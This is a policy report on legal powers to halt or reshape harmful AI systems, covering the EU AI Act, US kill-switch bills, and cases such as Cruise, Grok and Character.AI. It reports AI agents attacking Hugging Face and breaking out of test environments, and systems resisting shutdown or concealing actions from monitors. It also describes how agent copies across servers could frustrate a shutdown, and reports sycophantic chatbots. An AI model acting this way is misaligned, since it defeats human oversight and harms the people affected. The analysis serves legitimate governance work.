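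There are no public figures on how many customers switched to a competitor during the 19 days. They had many alternatives, including Anthropic's older models and those of OpenAI and Google, and most could probably use one of these for ordinary work. An attacker who wants an ability that many models share could probably switch too. A stop order reduces frontier-level risk mainly when the withdrawn model can do something dangerous that no other available model can, and only until a competitor catches up.

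### Cruise's driverless taxis in California

California's action against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, shows how a stop order can work when a company needs a permit to operate. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

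On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy driverless cars. It had concluded that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented how safe they were. The suspension had no end date, so Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could resume driverless operations. It could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

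Soon after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the United States and recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds after a crash. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, which had never resumed driverless service in California. The suspension contributed to that decision, but the business was also losing a great deal of money. The end of funding was still the most lasting result of any stop order discussed here.

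Passengers could switch to Waymo, a competitor that still had its state permits. This was a better outcome than Italians moving from ChatGPT to whatever chatbot they could find, because the state could suspend Waymo's permits too. A licensing system lets regulators stop one company without pushing its customers towards unregulated alternatives.

A regulator can also require a repair without suspending the service. In December 2023, the federal road safety agency had Tesla recall two million cars over its Autosteer feature. Tesla sent out a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and, as Perez notes, every car stayed on the road. This disrupts drivers much less than a suspension, but it exposes the public to the fault until the update arrives, and afterwards if the update doesn't work.

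### National blocks on Grok

In January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People had been using it to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations that month but left the service running.

X, the social network where many people used Grok, limited the chatbot's image tools and said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access to Grok later in January. Indonesia did the same at the start of February but warned that it could block Grok again.

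Neither block clearly caused these changes. X had begun restricting the image tools just before Indonesia acted, and several governments were pressing it at once. The blocks probably added to the pressure, but two countries that account for a small part of a company's business have limited power over it on their own. The investigations carried the risk of larger penalties in larger markets.

The blocks also addressed only part of the problem. Someone in another country could still use Grok to make an image of an Indonesian woman, and a user inside Indonesia could use a VPN or image software that runs on a home computer. X's restrictions could protect people in every country, but only from images made with Grok. For this kind of harm, a national block is most useful as a way to make the company change its product everywhere.

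### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

These cases are unusual because someone intervened. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify incidents from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

No one stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or 80%. Private organisations, such as the developer, made 76 of the 241 stops. Regulators or governments ordered 58 and courts ordered 41, which together account for about 8% of all the systems. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and a technical mechanism inside the system stopped the other 32.

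The figures depend heavily on what counts as a stop. Perez excludes withdrawals that come after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. He does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. The two cases are hard to tell apart under his rule, and a broader definition would produce a figure lower than 80%.

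The two models' labels for what stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most incidents fall into one category. Two coders who each labelled 80% of incidents "no stop" at random would agree on that label 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that allows for chance agreement, runs from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for whether anyone could have stopped it.

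Perez set rules in advance for resolving disagreements, and made the final decision himself in many of the harder cases. He also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five. He chose difficult ones, so the error rate across all the incidents is probably lower, but the check shows that both models can make the same mistake. The main finding is more reliable than these problems suggest, because resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share with no stop to about 86%.

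The database is a larger source of uncertainty. It records what journalists and others report, so it is unlikely to include a system that was quietly switched off before it did any damage. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) gives a very different picture. It covers 40 cases in which people had campaigned against a harmful algorithm or its owner had already abandoned it. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 (60%), but the researchers chose well-documented cases and counted systems that ended years after the harm began. In Arkansas, for instance, an algorithm that cut disabled people's home-care hours stayed in use for about three years before the state dropped it, following a court ruling against it. Public pressure may well make owners more likely to stop using a harmful system, though it often works slowly.

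Perez also asked what was missing when nobody stopped a system. In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but nobody had the means to carry it out. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked a legal power or duty and 126 lacked the technology. The legal share is large partly because he counted deepfakes, the fake images and recordings that make up much of the database, as a legal gap. He accepts, however, that no one can reliably screen for them in advance. A reader who gives more weight to that limit would class many of them as technical gaps.

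The pattern reverses for agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Of the 35 gaps involving agents, 30 were technical, though the sample is small and most of the cases involved vehicles and robots rather than software. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted an attempt to stop or correct it: a Cruise taxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022, and a version of Grok that kept returning to a political topic in 2025. But the data end before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face stopped that attack with its own defences before anyone had traced it to OpenAI, so even a regulator with full legal power to halt the agents would not have known whom to order.

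## Who has the legal power to stop a frontier model

The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a frontier model, and can fine the developer for refusing. Few other authorities have such an explicit power. When the US government wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on export controls, which are meant to prevent foreign access to sensitive technology.

### How the Commission can have a model withdrawn

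The European Commission's powers come from the EU's AI Act, and its AI Office carries out most of the work. The Commission usually starts by asking for information. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation a developer has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's answers to information requests are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The AI Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

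Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, although these are more drastic. On this wording, the Commission could request a withdrawal without evaluating the model. The developer could then challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice, which can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Recital 169.

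A case can also end in a settlement. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and close the case. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies often avoid a formal finding that they broke the law by promising to change their conduct. A settlement is faster than a contested withdrawal, but it can include only commitments the developer is willing to make.

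Under Article 101, refusing a requested measure can bring a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. If Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the third quarter's, it will take in about $50 billion for the year, so a fine in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, the fine would equal about 41 days of EU sales. A company might pay that to keep a profitable model on the market. The article also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would add up until the company complied, but it doesn't specify how large they can be or when the Commission may impose them.

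All these powers became enforceable on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. A regulation that took effect eight days later sets out how developers must give access to their models and how fine proceedings work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission has said it will use its new powers when technical compliance dialogues, its "first tool of choice", are not enough.

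### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's first requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question is whether the models can break out of the environments they run in.

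The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It had therefore not taken either case beyond the first step of the procedure four months after its powers took effect.

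Both attacks happened during testing, and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission has no power over the incidents. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial outside the laboratory to collect data about a system's intended use, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

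The Commission has a better argument based on the duties that begin before release. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Act clearly applies to some activity during development. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company would also have a weaker claim to the exemption if it was testing a model it already sold.

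*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers can fall under the Act by publishing their work on platforms such as GitHub. That would mean the research exemption has limits, but it doesn't settle whether the exemption covers a company that kept its test agents private. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could have a chatbot withdrawn from sale in Paris but could not use the Act against an unreleased model that attacked a company there.

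### Stop powers in Korea, Vietnam and China

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, seven of which have binding requirements about stopping, and found that none fully explains how different organisations should coordinate a stop or when a system may return to use. For example, the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, have a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". Perez points out that the requirement does not specify who may stop the system, when they may do so, or what counts as a safe state.

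South Korean officials could act quickly under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which lets the head of a central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. That probably excludes a cyberattack that only steals data. The provider must comply unless it has a legitimate reason not to. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (about $21,000), equal to ten seconds of Anthropic's revenue.

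Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, gives the developer or provider first responsibility for responding to a serious incident. The company must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. Officials can also demand a suspension, a recall or a new assessment. This power covers more kinds of harm than Korea's emergency shutdown, but it applies to incidents that have already happened.

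China has no general AI law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Chatbots that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, which gives officials a say before launch. However, the rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China.

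### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose information and report incidents, but they give no official the power to halt a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed this ban.

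SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model, and any derivative models under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to describe when it would carry out a shutdown. Cloud companies would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

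The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. The Attorney General could have asked a judge to enforce this with an injunction. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, so its speed would have depended on the courts. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

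Without such a law, a state can still use general laws, as California is doing in its case against OpenAI. The case relies partly on public nuisance law, which was not designed for AI and leaves the judge to decide what a safe developer would do.

### Two bills in Congress

Federal law has no dedicated procedure for stopping an AI model. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, acknowledges the risks of frontier models and agents but, as Perez notes, does not specify who may order them stopped. Two House bills would fill this gap in different ways.

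Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, on July 23. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the system from answering requests, and shut it down entirely.

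The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include:

- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- a system concealing its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
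- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the first requires actual harm, so the Secretary could act on an early warning such as an agent disabling its monitor.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the system's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance through an audit, inspection or other review. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court.

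A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone might not persuade a company to switch off its most profitable model. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and defying a judge is much riskier.

A larger weakness is that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its text dates from July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the attack was part of a structured test, and the department could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped. The bill does not clearly settle the matter.

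The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no incident had occurred. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. To continue the suspension after that, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and need a new finding for each renewal. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. A company could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to decide.

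The bill would make stop orders more predictable, but courts generally could not review a provisional order before the final one. If an order mistakenly covered all of Anthropic's models for 45 days, the company could lose about $8.3 billion in revenue. The bill partly compensates by requiring the Secretary to justify the order at a hearing inside the department.

It would also become the only way for the executive branch to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to repeat the June directive for that reason would have to follow the new procedure, but they might avoid it by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export control.

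Neither bill is close to becoming law. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the act as still in committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The lawsuit to freeze frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

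The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Under the law, a judge can bar a practice that a company only "proposes" to engage in, so the plaintiffs don't have to wait for a catastrophe.

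To sue under this law, the nonprofits must show that the practice cost them money or property, as private plaintiffs have had to since 2004. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by spending its resources to counter a threat to its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit itself. The nonprofits could point to what they have spent dealing with AI harms.

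Winning on the substance will be harder. An executive's warning that future models could be catastrophic is good evidence that the company knew of the danger, but it doesn't show that developing those models is unlawful today. The companies will probably argue that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry. A judge would also have to define a "new" model, since developers update theirs constantly. A narrower order, such as a ban on a particular kind of self-improvement, would be easier to justify and enforce.

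By November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no company had filed a response. A full freeze would affect frontier-level risk more than any other remedy in this section, because it would cover both development and release at several leading developers at once. It would not bind other developers, including those in China, so the time gained would depend on how far behind they were.

### What the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX specified

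The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. It acted before it knew the cause, because satellite data and wreckage suggested that the crashes were similar. The order covered US airlines and all 737 MAX flights in US territory, but airlines could get permission to move planes without passengers.

Investigators found that flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down because of false readings from a single sensor. When the FAA lifted the grounding order in November 2020, it required new software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a test flight for every grounded plane, and new pilot training. FAA inspectors, rather than Boeing's staff, would approve each newly built plane. Other regulators made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the plane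 again until January 2023.

Compared with this procedure, the powers over AI leave a good deal open.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | The FAA | The European Commission | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Commerce |
| What justifies it | Evidence that two crashes were similar | A stop is "necessary and appropriate" | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
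| What stops | Passenger flights | Supply of the model in the EU | Some or all use of the system | Development, release or internal use |
| What evidence to keep | Wreckage and flight recorders, under separate accident rules | Article 93 does not say | Weights and operating records | The emergency section does not say |
| What allows a return | Listed repairs, tests and pilot training | Article 93 does not say | The bill does not say | Criteria stated in each order |

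Of the three AI measures, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to setting conditions for a model's return to use, and only the AI Kill Switch Act explicitly requires preserving evidence. A good law would include both provisions. But even the FRONTIER Act only requires the Secretary to write criteria for each order, and no accepted test shows that a frontier model is safe again. The FAA could require a specific repair because investigators had found the fault, whereas an AI developer can often block one known way of misusing a model without knowing how many others remain.

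The 737 MAX also shows that officials with the power to ground a plane may not use it in time. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

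### A model used only inside the company

Most existing powers are poorly suited to stopping a developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own staff indefinitely. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model under Article 93 affects its supply to customers, and an internal model has no customers. The Commission could instead try to request steps to reduce the risk, but the developer would probably invoke the research exemption. China's rules exclude internal models. The AI Kill Switch Act apparently does too, because it covers only companies that make their system available to others.

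The June 2026 directive affected internal use only for Anthropic's foreign employees, so an export control is a poor way to stop a model that is dangerous no matter who runs it. A court injunction could cover everyone in the company. In principle, California could obtain one in its case against OpenAI, but that would take months or years unless a judge granted temporary relief.

The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use. It would also help the government learn of dangers by requiring the largest developers to get assessments from licensed outside organisations, which would have to tell the Secretary of an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. This requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company with an equally dangerous internal model would still be subject to a stop order,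 but the government might not know about the danger.

### Published weights

A stop order, like a deletion order, cannot reach copies of published weights on other people's machines. SB 1047 therefore limited a full shutdown to models under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights without running it as a service, because that developer may earn far less than $500 million from the model.

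An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone who knew of the order and acted with the developer. It would also cover versions of the model made by further training, compression or merging. The order might therefore stop a business partner from relaunching the model under another name. It probably would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights months earlier and was running them alone.

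Once a model's weights are published, authorities could still make it harder to use by having hosting sites remove it and cloud companies refuse to run it. This would stop many ordinary users but not a determined attacker with enough computers. A power to stop such a model is therefore most effective before publication. The FRONTIER Act could block a release if the Secretary recognised an imminent catastrophic risk in time. The Commission would have more trouble acting before release, because a model not yet on the market may still fall under the research exemption.

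### Agents running on several companies' servers

An AI agent may use one company's model, another's software and a third's servers, and have passwords for services run by others. If the model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can stop the agent by cutting off its access to the model. This doesn't work if the agent can switch to a different model or run a copy of published weights.

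Suppose an AI agent has copies on five companies' servers, and any surviving copy can restart the others. A shutdown order then works only if all five companies remove their copies. If each company has an independent 90% chance of doing so within an hour, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That chance falls as more companies host copies, especially if they are in different countries and only some have to obey the order.

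The existing powers mostly deal with one company at a time. The AI Kill Switch Act allows an order against the covered company "at issue", so stopping an agent that runs across several companies could require several orders, and some of those companies might earn too little to be covered. Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise many of the products that other companies build on those models. SB 1047's requirement for cloud companies would have provided a way to stop an agent through its cloud provider if its developer could not.

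Perez proposes that the law require the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it, and let an authority order infrastructure companies to make emergency stops. Authorities and independent evaluators would also have an enforceable right to the evidence they need to justify a stop. This fits the problem better than an order to the developer alone, but cutting off a cloud account could also shut down a hospital's booking system or a factory that depends on the same servers. An authority would need to know which processes belong to the agent before ordering a stop.

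## Orders to change a product or how the company is run

A conduct order usually does less damage than a stop order, because customers keep the service. But the authority has to decide exactly what the company must do differently, then check for years that it complies. A typical FTC order specifies the practice the company must end or the programme it must set up, and sets deadlines. Like the Everalbum order, it usually requires sworn reports and often lasts 20 years.

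A company that breaks such an order can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation at 2025 rates, and each day of a continuing failure counts separately. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 25 seconds in the third quarter of 2026, so a company that size could afford to ignore the order for a very long time if a court counted only days. If the court instead counted every affected user, the penalty for a breach involving a million people could in theory reach $53 billion.

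If a company disobeys an injunction, a judge can hold it in contempt, impose a fine that grows every day until it obeys, and refer the matter to prosecutors. But the order must make clear what the company has to do. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data security programme, because the order gave judges no definite standard to enforce. An order to make a frontier model reasonably safe would have the same weakness. An order to keep test agents off the internet would be much easier to enforce, but a developer could obey it and still lose control of its agents in a way nobody had foreseen.

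### Age checks and warnings on chatbots

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop using Italians' data. Luka said that Replika excluded minors, but the chatbot had no age check. Luka then added an age check. In April 2025 the authority fined the company €5 million, found that the new check still had several faults, and ordered Luka to comply with the law.

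Italy's competition authority has focused on hallucinations, the false or misleading statements that chatbots sometimes produce. In April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed investigations into the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. It made no finding that they had broken the law. The companies agreed to warn users before they sign up and to display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window. According to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, they had 120 days to comply before they risked fines, but the authority said the warnings below the chat windows were already in place.

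Anyone can verify these changes by opening the app. But they don't make the answers more accurate, and users may soon stop noticing a line of text that never changes. DeepSeek also promised to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations, which could improve the model itself, but the authority accepted that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. During the negotiations, DeepSeek agreed to launch an Italian version of its chatbot, its first for a specific country, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). Improvements made only to that version would not help users elsewhere.

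American states have mostly sued or negotiated, and the companies have changed their products before any court ordered them to. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. Several states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and it introduced age checks and daily limits. Kentucky sued three months later, becoming the first state to bring a consumer case against the company, according to the training company AI CERTs. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state asked for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement.

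The announcement therefore came before Kentucky's lawsuit but after a year of legal pressure. The families' lawsuits probably mattered at least as much as the states' investigations. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the families' cases. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the settlements required any change to the product.

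### Voluntary limits when a company is sold

By October 2026 Character.AI was bankrupt. A coalition of 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's limits for minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A conduct order could have prevented a buyer from reversing the limits, since such orders can bind a company's successors, as the Everalbum order bound Everalbum's.

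The sale of Character.AI's assets was to include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The states wanted nine conditions attached to any sale, but *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company's 48-page draft contract left out all of them. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) found that the offer pending the day before the auction put no privacy limits on the buyer.

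Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's brand, apps and AI models at auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI says the new owner is committed to upholding its safety standards. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), from The News International, reports that the states are still contesting the sale ahead of a court hearing in December. If the judge makes limits for minors a condition of approval, the buyer will be legally required to keep a promise it could otherwise drop at any time.

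California's SB 243, passed in 2025, already imposes some duties on any owner of a chatbot platform. Platforms must have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). They must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and block sexually explicit material. But a new owner could meet all of these requirements and still let minors back into open-ended chats.

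### The states' cases against OpenAI

In December 2025 a coalition of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking for safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings. They wanted commitments by January 16, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. The letter was a request, so ignoring it would not have breached an order.

Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violent attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, notes that states had already won $942 million from Meta with a similar approach.

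OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stricter safeguards, two months before the eight states sued. OpenAI also offers reminders to take breaks. A court order requiring these features would mainly stop OpenAI from removing them. An order to make ChatGPT less agreeable would require more, because OpenAI would have to change how it trains or instructs the model. The court would also need a way to measure agreeableness, such as testing how often the model endorses a set of plainly delusional statements.

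### Testing whether Tesla's software recall worked

US car safety regulators have tried to measure whether a software change reduced harm. Before Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. It found that Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was involved in 467 crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. The agency concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla's update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the steering feature, and could suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

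In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether Tesla's recall had worked. It had identified 20 crashes involving cars with the update, and its own tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it, so some drivers could go on much as before.

The crash numbers do not show whether the update helped. The earlier 467 crashes averaged about seven a month, while the 20 recent ones, over roughly four and a half months, averaged between four and five. However, the agency had probably not yet learned of some recent crashes. On the other hand, far more Teslas were on the road in 2024 than in 2018, so the same monthly number would have meant a lower risk per car. A fair test would compare crashes per mile driven with the feature on, before and after the update and on similar roads. NHTSA needed data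 from Tesla to make that comparison, and requested it.

The investigation was still open in October 2025, when NHTSA began another one into traffic violations by cars using Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. California got a quicker result on marketing. In December 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" misled customers, and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, which may correct what buyers believe but doesn't change how the car drives. In February 2026 the department said it would not suspend the licence.

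A regulator could test a repaired AI model in much the same way. It could run the same attacks before and after the repair, then try variants the developer had not seen. It would also need reports of incidents after the model returned to use, because a model may pass a test and still fail with real users.

### How Apple complied with an order and defeated its purpose

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its control of payments in iPhone apps. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let developers include links and buttons that send customers elsewhere to pay. The order was meant to give developers a way around Apple's usual 30% commission.

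Apple allowed the links in January 2024, after its appeals had failed, but introduced a 27% commission on purchases made through them. Apple took $3 from a $10 purchase inside the app and $2.70 from the same purchase made through a link. A card company charging a typical 2.9% plus 30 cents would take another 59 cents from the link purchase, so the developer would pay $3.29 in total, compared with $3 inside the app. Apple also controlled how the links looked and showed customers a full-screen warning before they left the app. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

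In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt. Internal documents showed that Apple had expected its terms to make the links unattractive, and she found that a finance executive had lied under oath about how Apple set its commission. She barred Apple from charging any commission on these purchases and referred the company and the executive to federal prosecutors. Within about a week, Spotify and Amazon's Kindle app had added links for US customers, which is good evidence that the contempt order achieved what the original order had not.

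An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but ruled that a permanent ban on any commission went too far, and sent the case back for the judge to consider a reasonable fee. Apple has taken the dispute to the Supreme Court, where it is pending. Apple argued in the lower court that a judge cannot hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order if the company has followed its wording. If the Supreme Court accepts that argument, authorities writing an order will have to anticipate far more ways of avoiding it.

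An AI developer could respond similarly to an order to check users' ages by asking them to type in a date of birth, which a child can easily invent. If ordered to respond to users in crisis, it could show a telephone number and then let the harmful conversation continue. An order that set a result, such as a maximum share of underage test accounts that can get through, would be harder to satisfy with token measures, but enforcing it would still take time. More than three and a half years passed between the first order against Apple and the contempt finding, long enough for a frontier developer to replace its models several times.

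### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, with conditions, not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. They were involved because they have authority over charities, and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The conditions did not result from a court finding that OpenAI had broken the law, but they govern safety decisions at a frontier developer more directly than any of the orders discussed above.

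The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's usual standards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

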